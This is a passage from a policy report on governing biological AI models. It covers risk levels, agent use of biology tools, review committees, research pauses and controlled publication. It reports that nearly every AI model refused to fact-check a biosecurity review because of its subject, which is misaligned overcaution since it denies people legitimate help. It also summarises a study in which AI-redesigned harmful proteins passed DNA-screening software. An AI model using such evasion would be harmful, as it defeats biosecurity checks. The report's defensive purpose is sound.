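There is even less evidence for scientific foundation models. Neither trial was designed to measure what a specialised protein or genome model adds, and both recruited novices, while the people best placed to misuse a genome model already have some training. Chan and colleagues expect the gain to vary with the user. People with basic university biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A well-funded state programme may gain little in relative terms, yet a small improvement there could matter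 more than a large one for a lone amateur. A single number from 1 to 4 can't show these differences, so the written rating should say which users the rater had in mind.

A risk level is best treated as a decision about how much care to take, not as an estimate of the probability of harm, which nobody has the data to make.

### When an agent operates the tool

Many biological tools are hard to use because they run from a command line, expect data in a particular format and return output that only a specialist can interpret. A rater might reasonably have counted this difficulty as a safeguard. AI agents weaken that safeguard, and they can do so after the rating, even if nobody changes the rated model.

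*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven leading language models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All did worse when the question described a realistic project and left them to work out what the project needed. The agents could operate two real tools, one for predicting immune evasion and one for protein design, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help. So the skill barrier to using biological tools was lower by mid-2026 but had not disappeared.

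Closed-weight models often refused requests on risky subjects. A rater should not rely on those refusals, since users can choose an open-weight agent and modify it. Refusals also block legitimate users, such as Turner, who gave up on having AI agents fact-check the biosecurity review after nearly every model refused because of the subject.

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to test agents and biological tools in combination, because together they may have abilities that neither shows alone. It also says agents might approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. That would make any restriction less useful, though how well agents can do this is still uncertain. Full testing with several agents is probably too much to ask of a university laboratory below level 3. A less demanding rule is to assume that the user has a competent agent and not to lower a model's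 risk rating because its interface is difficult to use.

### Monitoring in place of a fixed rating

The National Academies committee wanted the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to follow an "if-then" strategy that does not rate individual models. If someone collected dataset X, the two agencies would monitor for capability Y; if capability Y appeared, they would watch for output Z.

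The committee gave four examples of developments and how to respond to them. If clear links between viral sequences and disease severity become known, it suggested evaluating whether models can predict or design severity. If good data connecting viral family trees to the course of epidemics become available, it suggested looking for new models of transmissibility. If models start to infer how pathogens cause disease and spread, it suggested watching for attempts to modify pathogens. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can multiply, it suggested assessing the risk of weapons development.

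Once a development crosses a threshold, evaluators weigh four factors from an earlier National Academies framework: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and how well others could limit the damage. These factors cover much of what the NTI levels omit.

Turner defends the approach in *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) because it ties restrictions to things people can observe and lets useful research continue in the meantime. That is an advantage over rating a model by guessing at its future abilities. But the approach works only if someone has written down the thresholds, and the committee left that to the agencies. The Evo viruses show why written thresholds matter. Most of the designs failed and the rest infect only bacteria, so it is unclear whether the model "predictably" generated a novel virus. A strict reader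 would say the condition was met within six months of the report, while a more relaxed one would say it is still some way off.

If-then monitoring is also difficult to apply to models with open weights, because it works only if people can still act when a trigger is met, and nobody can recall published weights. It therefore suits hosted models well, but for any model intended for open release, the triggers have to be checked before the weights are published.

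A funder can use both methods together. The level sets a laboratory's current requirements, and a short list of triggers defines when that level is no longer valid.

### Rating the example project

With the two versions of the genome model side by side, the laboratory's worksheet would look like this.

| | General genome model | Version trained on virus measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | Genome design | Prediction of pathogen traits |
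| Fit with a misuse scenario | Loose | Close |
| New experimental data | None | Yes, and central to the model |
| Novel designs | Possible, but untested | Not its purpose |
| Generality | Very broad | One virus |
| Level | 2 | 4 |

The general model matches the level 2 example almost exactly. The other version is narrower, but it matches the level 4 example closely enough that this doesn't lower its rating. Both ratings depend on judgements that another rater could make differently.

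The rating of the virus-trained version depends first on whether the virus is high-risk. If the laboratory had used a virus that causes mild illness, the model would look more like the level 3 example. The rating should also take account of the model's accuracy, which the NTI examples do not mention. The laboratory can test accuracy without new experiments by keeping some of its measurements out of training and checking how well the model predicts them, and a funder should expect to see the result. If the model does no better than tools that anyone can already download, its release would add less risk than level 4 implies, and a reviewer could fairly lower the rating.

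The general model's level 2 rating is the less secure of the two because it depends heavily on the phrase about lacking laboratory validation, which treats an untested ability as a weak one. A laboratory could keep its model's rating low by not testing it. If a collaborator built some of the model's designs and they worked, the model would no longer match the level 2 example, although the model itself would not have changed. The Evo team's model already fails to match it, unless raters decide that success with harmless bacterial viruses doesn't count, and Carter and Butchello do not address that case. Where nobody has tested a broad model, "unknown" is the accurate entry, and the rater has to argue from the training data and from similar models that the ability is probably weak.

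The two ratings also depend on each other. Anyone with the general model's weights and the virus measurements can repeat the fine-tuning and get something close to the level 4 version. If the laboratory posts the general model and also deposits the measurements in a public database, as journals and funders often encourage, it has in effect released both versions. The general model is a 2 on its own but a 4 when rated together with the data. Yet publishing the measurements would make the virus-trained version look less special under the NTI factors, because others could then get its data.

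The worksheet needs a line for what else the laboratory plans to publish and, beside the general model's rating, a few triggers for reassessment. Three are enough here: the release of measurements on a dangerous pathogen, by this laboratory or another; a successful laboratory test of the model's own designs; and evidence that an agent can carry out the fine-tuning for an unskilled user. The laboratory should check all three on the day it plans to post the weights, because a rating made at the grant application may be two or three years old by then.

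## Reviewing a project before release

The laboratory in the example project rated its own models, giving the general genome model a 2 and the version trained on virus measurements a 4. Because the laboratory wants to publish the models and its university will share the credit, someone else should check the ratings before release. American universities have used committees to review risky biology experiments for about fifty years, and the record of those committees shows where a review of models is likely to go wrong.

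### National and local biosafety committees

NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when scientists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Two years later, NIH published safety guidelines for such work. The committee was mostly scientists at first and later included ethicists, lawyers and members of the public. It met in public and advised NIH on the rules and on unfamiliar kinds of experiments.

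Local committees handle routine reviews of gene research. An institution that receives NIH money for this research must register an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. A few of the riskiest experiments need approval from both the committee and NIH. Many need the committee's approval before they start, and others need only a notice to the committee as they begin. Much everyday gene work is exempt.

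NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience grew. In 2019 it ended the national committee's reviews of gene-therapy trials, by then the committee's best-known work, because it judged that other regulators now covered them. NIH thus used scarce expertise where the science was new and withdrew it once the work became familiar. It was weaker at following projects after approval. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, NIH learned that researchers in similar trials had failed to promptly report most of the serious medical problems to the agency.

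### Committees for dual-use research

The 2014 DURC policy required a second kind of committee, the institutional review entity, also with at least five members. A researcher who worked with a listed agent had to notify the committee, which decided whether the project counted as DURC. If it did, the institution had 30 days to tell the funder and 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. The committee then checked the project every year. The process started with the researcher's notice, so a review could begin well after the grant was awarded.

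When NIH prepared to apply the 2024 policy, it planned for researchers with a possibly covered project to go to the committee once NIH asked them for further materials, which it normally does shortly before an award. NIH withdrew this procedure in May 2025, and its *Implementation Update* encouraged researchers to assess their own portfolios instead. The next month, NIH gave grant holders 13 days to report any work that met the new definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

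The best evidence on how local reviewers saw their task comes from a two-day workshop in October 2024. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed more than 200,000 words of discussion there among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Most participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but did not know how to apply it. They could not tell what "directly" or "highly" meant, so two universities could reach opposite decisions under the same rule. One participant asked whether the committee would have to reopen about 200 existing protocols.

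The plan for reducing risk caused particular trouble because participants didn't know who would judge it or whether it meant dropping the experiment, using a different organism or restricting publication. One said, "You can write a document that has the word plan in it." Others expected researchers to learn to word proposals to avoid review. Another said that in practice the committee changed only how it treated the data and their presentation, not how it managed the laboratory work.

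The study found that experienced reviewers expected the policy to add paperwork without much gain in safety. It cannot show that reviews missed dangerous work, because organisers invited the participants and the policy they discussed never took effect. COGR, an association of research universities, also warned of substantial new burdens, and the government offered no money to cover them.

### The 2017 review and its three projects

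Under the 2017 framework for enhanced pathogens, a group of federal officials from fields including biosafety, security, law and ethics advised the Department of Health and Human Services on whether to fund a project. The group reviewed a proposal only if the funding agency, usually NIH, expected the work to create or use an enhanced pathogen and referred it. The agency made the referral after scientists had judged the proposal's merit and before it awarded funding.

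By early 2023 the group had reviewed only three projects, possibly because few laboratories do such work. But nobody outside NIH could easily check the projects that NIH had decided not to refer, and two government audits in January 2023 found weaknesses in the referral step.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the department had set no standard for when a funder should "reasonably anticipate" an enhanced pathogen. The office also criticised the department for telling the public too little about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria.

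The department's inspector general examined NIH grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH had decided that the coronavirus work did not need departmental review, and instead added a grant condition requiring EcoHealth to stop and report if altered viruses grew much faster than the originals. NIH needed information from a progress report to check this, but the report arrived late, and NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the due date. EcoHealth disputed parts of the audit's account.

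Critics had long objected that funders were reviewing their own work, and the audits partly support this objection. They show that NIH alone chose the project, decided whether outsiders would see it and had to catch its own errors of judgement, though they don't show that it hid dangerous projects. Institutions have a similar conflict of interest, since their committee members work alongside researchers whose grants help fund the university. Gillum and colleagues cite research finding that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements, and a committee of their colleagues may find it hard to insist on them.

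### Attestation and an independent body

The July 2026 policy keeps these early steps and adds signatures and an outside check. Before applying for federal life-science money, an investigator must state in writing whether the project is or might become dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the institution attests that the investigator has answered correctly. The funding agency then checks the answers and looks for projects that the investigator and the institution both missed.

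If a project might meet the definition, the investigator and the institution's review entity write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before applying for funding. The entity needs at least five members with life-science expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the entity then prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work outside the prohibited category. A single independent body reviews the assessment and plan for the whole government and should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work.

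The attestations identify who made each judgement, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false one. This encourages researchers to be honest, but also to avoid doubtful work. 虎嗅网 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

The United States government presents the new body as a way to restore public trust through impartial evaluation. The body must disclose its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year, which answers part of the 2023 criticism. But the government leaves its creation to the funding agencies, allows officials to sit on it and lets it only make recommendations. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed an independent agency established by law, which would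 be further removed from the funders.

The new body's only direct check on projects that nobody flags is a random audit, which may cover up to 25% of negative attestations each year but has no required minimum. Even at the full rate, an incorrect attestation would have a three-in-four chance of not being audited that year. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that investigators and institutions still bear the initial responsibility for identifying risky work.

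### Progress since July

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Both deadlines have passed. In the latest entry of its tracker, dated 16 November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist and told institutions to keep monitoring for agency guidance. NIH has said that the projects it paused in 2025 will stay paused until its own requirements are in place. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities, so some may have to choose members before they know the detailed standards. Participants in the 2024 workshop had asked for the guidance to be released with the policy.

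NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes replacing the gene-splicing guidelines with a biosafety policy for all biomedical laboratory research on biohazards. The policy would also cover research funded by others at any institution that receives NIH money. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the draft remains under consideration.

According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), under the draft institutions would give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would have to approve every four years. They would also post their local committee's membership and all incident reports on their websites. Minutes of committee meetings since June 2025 are already public, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. One or a few members could approve specified low-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. But NIH would have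 to approve the first request to relax containment for the more dangerous groups of pathogen.

The draft does not cover model release, because it applies only to work "in laboratory settings". Two of its ideas would still suit models. A single trained reviewer could clear low-risk models quickly, and a laboratory that wanted to lower a high rating could be required to get approval from outside its institution.

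### What carries over to models

Local committees would struggle to review models because their members' expertise is in other fields. The 2026 policy requires life-science expertise on the institution's review entity. Its list for the national body covers fields from microbiology to law enforcement and cybersecurity but omits machine learning, although the body may add other relevant fields. A microbiologist can judge whether a predicted trait matters, but may not notice that a developer tested a model on data too similar to its training set. A machine-learning researcher can spot the flawed test but may not know whether the trait matters, so a useful review needs both.

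The policy's scope is also causing confusion. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) says that the July policy applies to all life-science research, including computational work. That is true of the attestation but not, in most cases, of the prohibitions. A researcher who read only this summary might expect a committee to review a new genome model, but the committee could conclude from the policy that it had nothing to review.

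Timing is the larger difference. An annual check can work for a virus experiment that lasts years, but a well-funded laboratory could train a large biological model in a few weeks and fine-tune it in much less time. A model could therefore move from level 2 to level 4 between two annual reviews.

The 2026 policy requires researchers to halt work that may have become prohibited and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A model developer could follow a similar rule, but the rule would need a concrete trigger, such as a planned fine-tuning run on pathogen measurements. A trigger such as "if the model becomes dangerous" would require the developer to make the same uncertain prediction that the auditors criticised in 2023.

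A funder can't easily give the job to the new federal body either, because that body advises on whether to fund an experiment, and the riskiest decision about a model may come three years after the award. A small panel serving many grant holders would work better. Its members would be biologists, machine-learning researchers and biosecurity specialists with no stake in the projects they review. The panel would review models rated 3 or 4 and a random sample of those rated lower. The sample could catch models that were rated too low, whereas the 2017 system had no routine way to find projects that the funder should have referred. Local reviewers could clear the rest to keep the panel's workload manageable.

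### Three points for review

The funder should ask for three reviews, one at the grant award, one before training and one before release, because each review allows changes that are no longer possible by the next.

| Review point | What reviewers know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Grant award | Data plan, rough computing needs, expected risk level | Whether to fund the work, which data to collect, money for testing and hosting, promises about release |
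| Before training | The actual data and the training plan | Which data go in, which measurements to reserve for testing, who can copy the weights, triggers for another review |
| Before release | Test results, and what others have published | Form and timing of release, conditions on users, what to publish alongside the model |

Reviewers have the best evidence at the final review but the fewest options. If a laboratory cannot afford to host a model, refusing an open release may leave it with a model that nobody else can use, so reviewers will feel pressure to approve the release. At the first review, they can still reshape the whole project, but they have to rely on forecasts.

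When the grant is awarded, the example laboratory expects one version of its model to be rated level 2 and another level 4. The institution's committee might ask for a harmless stand-in for the virus, but reviews of the experiments don't cover the models, so the funder has to ask for the expected ratings separately. The funder adds money for hosting the level 4 version and testing both, and makes the release of either conditional on a later review. It also asks the laboratory to name someone who will report changes, because a condition that nobody monitors may fail, as EcoHealth's did.

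Before training, a local reviewer checks the general model's data for measurements of pathogen traits, finds none and clears the run within days. The virus measurements may not arrive until the second year. When they do, the panel carries out another review, although the laboratory regards the fine-tuning as a small extension of a model that has already passed. The panel asks the laboratory to set aside some measurements for testing and to agree in advance how accurate the model must be to keep its level 4 rating. If the laboratory chose that threshold after seeing the results, it could pick one that suited its publication plans. The panel can also ask for less risky data or advise against the run.

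Before release, the reviewers check the general model's triggers again. Nobody has published similar measurements or confirmed the model's own designs in a laboratory, so the level 2 rating stands. The reviewers then find that the laboratory plans to deposit its virus measurements in a public database in the same month. Because the two releases combined amount to level 4, the reviewers ask the panel to consider them together before either goes out.

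The panel also tests the second version against the reserved measurements. If its accuracy falls short of the agreed threshold, the panel can lower the rating, but the laboratory can't do so alone. If it meets the threshold, level 4 stands and the laboratory must restrict access to that version. The general model need not wait for that decision as long as the measurements stay private, so the panel should issue separate decisions for the two versions. A single decision would give the laboratory a reason to leave the riskier version out of its application.

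## Pausing work or withholding publication

The panel reviewing the example project's virus-trained model may need months to decide. In the meantime, the laboratory can carry on, stop work, or finish the work and withhold some of the results. Biologists have tried pausing work and withholding results several times since the 1970s, with mixed success. The outcomes depended on practical matters, such as who had agreed to the pause and whether anyone knew what would end it.

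### Four pauses

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA (gene-splicing) experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. These experiments would give bacteria toxin genes or drug resistance that they did not naturally have, or move genes from animal viruses into them. Berg's group also proposed an international meeting on the question early the next year.

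About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart under containment matched to its likely risk, while a few experiments should wait for better containment. NIH's 1976 safety guidelines built on their advice. The moratorium was voluntary, but few laboratories could do the work at the time, and the people asking for restraint were the ones who would have run the experiments. The pause gave scientists time to write rules before the technique spread, but nobody can show that it prevented an accident, since most of the feared hazards did not appear.

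By January 2012, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one working in the United States and Japan, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. On 20 January, with the publication of both teams' papers in doubt, they and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made the virus more transmissible in mammals and to any work with strains that already spread between ferrets. US agencies that ran or funded such research joined in. Members of the US government's biosecurity board called the dispute "another Asilomar-type moment" in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

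The halt was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In February 2012 a group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that it continue until authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. This replaced the end date with a condition that had no deadline and that no one in particular was responsible for meeting. Researchers resumed in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The following month the US government published new funding rules for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that the rules were a direct response to the dispute and that some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy with them.

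On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever paid for it, and mostly exempted studies of naturally occurring viruses, Newsday reported. The pause, which was to last until the government completed a risk assessment, left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. NIH said the pause would last until the end of a broader "deliberative process" that included advice from the biosecurity board and the National Research Council, in a statement carried by CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*.

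The pause lasted 38 months. The board delivered its advice in May 2016, but the pause continued until the Department of Health and Human Services issued its framework for reviewing enhanced pathogens in December 2017. Two scientists advising the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process could be stronger. The 2023 audits found weaknesses in the referral step.

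### The 2025 suspensions

Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, told agencies to suspend federally funded work that met its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time that several experts thought the wording was vague and overly broad. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would not accept requests for exceptions to suspensions or terminations under that definition. The 2014 pause had let agency heads exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

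NIH then had to list the grants that met the definition, and its staff and leadership disagreed about which to include. Staff at the infectious-disease institute identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The advocacy group Treatment Action Group (2025), citing the Washington Post, described the same events as Memoli overriding agency experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had found safe.

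The two accounts agree on most of the facts. NIH's leadership wanted to pause everything that might qualify and sort it out later, which would be defensible if the sorting took a few weeks, but it took much longer. Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and reported that Memoli had flagged 172 more for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. NIH suspended 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the order's clause on resistance to treatment and evading detection. According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find genes that already let the bacterium resist drugs, persist through treatment or evade the immune system. The group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so it is not neutral, but the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) made a similar complaint in a letter that month,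 objecting that the suspended work was already subject to a high level of review.

The July 2026 policy did not release the grants. By September NIH had halted at least several more, 虎嗅网 reported.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1, 2012–13 | Funding pause, 2014–17 | Grant suspensions, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | Scientists in the field | Scientists in the field; US agencies joined | The White House | The White House; NIH chose the grants |
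| What stopped | Named gene-splicing experiments | Work to make H5N1 spread between mammals, and work with strains that already did | New federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | About 40 grants, half of them on tuberculosis |
| What would end it | A better grasp of the hazards, with a meeting planned | 60 days, then agreed safety conditions | A risk assessment and expert advice | A new policy, then NIH's own requirements |
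| How long it lasted | Seven months to the meeting | A year | 38 months | Not over |
| What followed | The 1976 guidelines | New funding rules | The 2017 review framework | The July 2026 policy |

### The two H5N1 papers

The researchers' halt left open what to do with the results they already had. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had submitted his to *Nature*. Both papers described genetic changes associated with spread between ferrets. The US government, which had funded the work through NIH, asked an independent panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether the journals should publish them.

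On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was unanimous, and its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. It was not binding, but the journals delayed publishing the papers.

Members did not want the withheld details to be lost, because laboratories that track bird flu could check samples from poultry or patients for the listed genetic changes as a warning sign. The government therefore promised a way to share the details securely with people who had a legitimate need. The compromise depended on that promise, but the mechanism for sharing the details did not yet exist.

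In February 2012, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to consider whether the sensitive details of the H5N1 studies could be shared only with those who needed them. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, and they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They asked who would qualify for the details, which organisation would decide, how it would send the material and whether the recipients could keep it confidential. They concluded that no workable system could be ready in time. The people who needed the information worked in many countries under different laws, and the participants saw no realistic way to reach all of them while keeping the details secret. Redaction might not have stopped a capable wrongdoer either, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.

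Withholding the results also raised a problem of fairness. The viruses in these experiments had come through WHO's flu surveillance network, and in 2011 WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries that share viruses also share in the benefits. WHO warned in December that the H5N1 research must not undermine that framework. Keeping the results from the countries most exposed to the virus would have reflected badly on the framework. The Geneva group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, and preferred to publish them in full after a safety review and a public explanation of why the work mattered.

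The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it had revised manuscripts, presentations from the authors, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

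The majority concluded that the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data could improve surveillance, and they worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The six dissenters concluded from the same Fouchier manuscript that the modified viruses looked as pathogenic as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, watching for these particular mutations could distract from others, and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

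So the split was mostly about how dangerous the altered viruses were, and less about the value of openness. The earlier unanimous vote had rested on manuscripts that left the danger unclear. Kawaoka credited the reversal partly to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. If the board had questioned the authors closely in the autumn of 2011, it might have reached the March position three months sooner, though it would still have lacked the new field data.

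The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June. The board's majority and minority also agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give controlled access to sensitive findings, since others like these would soon follow. Because no such system existed in 2012, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing very little.

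### A DNA-screening paper with a controlled annex

Wittmann and colleagues withheld part of their material when they published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. They had tested whether AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins would get past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, and thousands did. The team, which included people from the suppliers and the companies that make the software, wrote and deployed improved versions of the software before publication.

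The work had begun two years earlier with a small trial by Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington, in which almost all the redesigned sequences passed. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, reports that the White House official then in charge of biosecurity saw the draft at a workshop in October 2023 and advised them against distributing it. They held back the full account while others worked on the fix. Software security researchers often do the same, telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing once a fix exists.

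James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, who worked on the project, described its prepublication review at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers disagreed widely about how much information was hazardous, and their opinions varied with their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence because the team kept removing material until every reviewer was satisfied. Reviewers could not settle the disagreement by testing the redesigned proteins as weapons. Diggans wanted shared categories of information hazard so that reviewers could discuss the risks in the same terms.

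This effectively gives each reviewer a veto. The 2012 board would then have kept Fouchier's details out of print, since six members opposed releasing them. The opposite problem is just as possible under a majority vote, which can dismiss a well-founded worry. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, told the same workshop that the company's outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. A narrower question makes agreement easier, but it can also leave out risks the developer hasn't thought of.

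The authors did not post all of their data and code openly. They gave the rest to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent non-profit organisation in Geneva, which sorts it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants give their name, institution and planned use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving anything. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of the usual open deposit of data and code.

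The arrangement answers most of the questions that stumped the Geneva group.

| Question from 2012 | Answer at IBBIS |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Researchers with a verifiable identity and a relevant purpose |
| Who decides? | IBBIS, advised by an expert committee |
| How much does each person get? | Only the tier that the stated purpose requires |
| Will it stay confidential? | Recipients sign a promise; nothing physically prevents a leak |
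| How long do the restrictions last? | IBBIS can declassify material, and another body can take over if IBBIS closes |

This was also an easier case than the H5N1 papers. The authors had two years to prepare, while the flu researchers had weeks. The withheld material is mainly useful to a fairly small group of screening specialists, many of whom already know one another, whereas the H5N1 details mattered to surveillance laboratories across the world. Anyone can learn the main finding without applying for access. A funder considering a similar scheme should ask IBBIS how many requests it has received, how many it has granted and how long they took, because a well-designed process that approves three people a year would be little better than the redaction of 2012.

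### When a pause works

The Asilomar pause worked because the letter named the experiments, the same people called for the pause and organised the meeting to reconsider it, and most scientists able to do the work had heard the argument. The 2012 halt also involved the right people, but the debate widened from two papers to safety standards for all such research, and then to what governments should fund. By 2014 it covered the risks and benefits of a whole field, which a risk assessment could not settle.

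A pause with no end date tends to last until the next policy is ready, and new policies take a long time. The 60-day halt lasted a year, and the 2014 pause continued for 19 months after the advice that was supposed to end it. The 2025 suspensions depended on a replacement policy that came more than ten months late, and NIH then still had to write its own requirements. None of these delays required bad faith, because officials who lift a pause too early get the blame for any accident, while the harm from a late decision falls on researchers and on patients whom nobody can identify.

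The research lost to pauses and restrictions is real but hard to measure. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told the National Academies workshop that the world knows less than it should about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows, partly because restrictions have made it hard to study. One expert's judgement can't establish how much of that gap comes from the restrictions, and Lipsitch, for one, called the 2014 pause "excellent news". Nobody can count the accidents that a pause prevented, either. The record therefore shows how well the pauses were run but offers little evidence about whether they made anyone safer.

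Whether a pause works depends as much on how many people can do the work as on its wording. In 1974 a letter could reach most of them. The 2014 pause restricted federal funding but was only a request to everyone else. Gronvall pointed out that stopping research or its publication in the United States does not stop it elsewhere. She cited a 1982 National Academies committee that considered whether openly published physics was helping the Soviet Union build missiles and concluded that the United States was safer leading openly than trying to keep its science secret. That argument is stronger when twenty laboratories have a technique than when only one does.

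### Pausing a model release

The case for waiting is stronger for a model than for a virus experiment, because posting the weights cannot be undone, whereas continuing an experiment for another month can usually be undone by stopping. Holding back finished weights also disrupts the laboratory less than halting research, because staff can go on testing the model and writing the paper. In most cases, a funder therefore needs only to delay the release and can let the work continue.

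The hold has to begin early, because a journal can't enforce one. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison explained at the workshop that developers may post a model before submission, with a preprint or after publication, and that some skip journals and use their own websites. By the time an editor sees a biosecurity problem, thousands of people may have the weights. Most journals also expect authors to share data and code, and Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* said that 98% of published studies include code. Editors do allow exceptions. Valda Vinson of *Science* said that they protect patients' privacy and handle biosecurity cases one at a time, but often reject intellectual property as a reason to withhold data. "We don't really have a good general solution," she said. A laboratory that expects to withhold weights should agree this with the journal before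 submitting, so that a reviewer does not make their release a condition of acceptance.

One participant suggested that if a model can design a novel pathogen with high fidelity, experts should review it before publication. This rule suits a hold well because it defines in advance what triggers one.

The two versions in the example project should be treated differently. Many groups could train a general genome model on public sequences, so withholding the general version for a year would deprive users of a tool and protect almost nobody. A short hold still makes sense, and two weeks should be enough to check whether any of the level 2 model's triggers has been met.

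For the version trained on virus measurements, one laboratory holds the scarce ingredient, so a hold can achieve something. The grant terms could set it out like this:

- **The question.** Does the model meet the accuracy threshold that the panel and the laboratory agreed before training?
- **Who answers.** The panel, using the measurements the laboratory set aside for testing.
- **The date.** Ninety days, the period the 2026 federal policy gives its own review body, with one extension if the panel explains in writing what it still needs to know.
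- **If the panel is late.** The weights stay private, the laboratory may publish its findings, and the funder has to account for the delay.
- **In an outbreak.** Vaccine researchers can ask for predictions from the model within days, which the laboratory runs for them.

The pauses of 2012, 2014 and 2025 had no equivalent of the fourth term. Each continued past its expected end, so the people responsible for the delay faced no consequences. Making the paper publishable by default gives the panel a reason to hurry, without risking the one step that can't be reversed. A stricter funder might want the paper held as well, and the panel could hold it if the text itself were hazardous. The last term matters because the mpox researchers who ran into AlphaFold 3's restrictions waited several weeks for access.

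The H5N1 case also suggests which parts of the paper are worth withholding. Skilled readers could have filled in the redacted methods because those methods were standard. This model's training recipe is also standard, so leaving it out would mainly make the paper harder to review. But readers cannot deduce thousands of laboratory measurements from a description of them. The paper can report how the model works, how accurate it is and which general features of the virus matter, while the laboratory keeps the measurements and the weights until the panel has finished.

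## Choosing between open weights, partial release and hosted access

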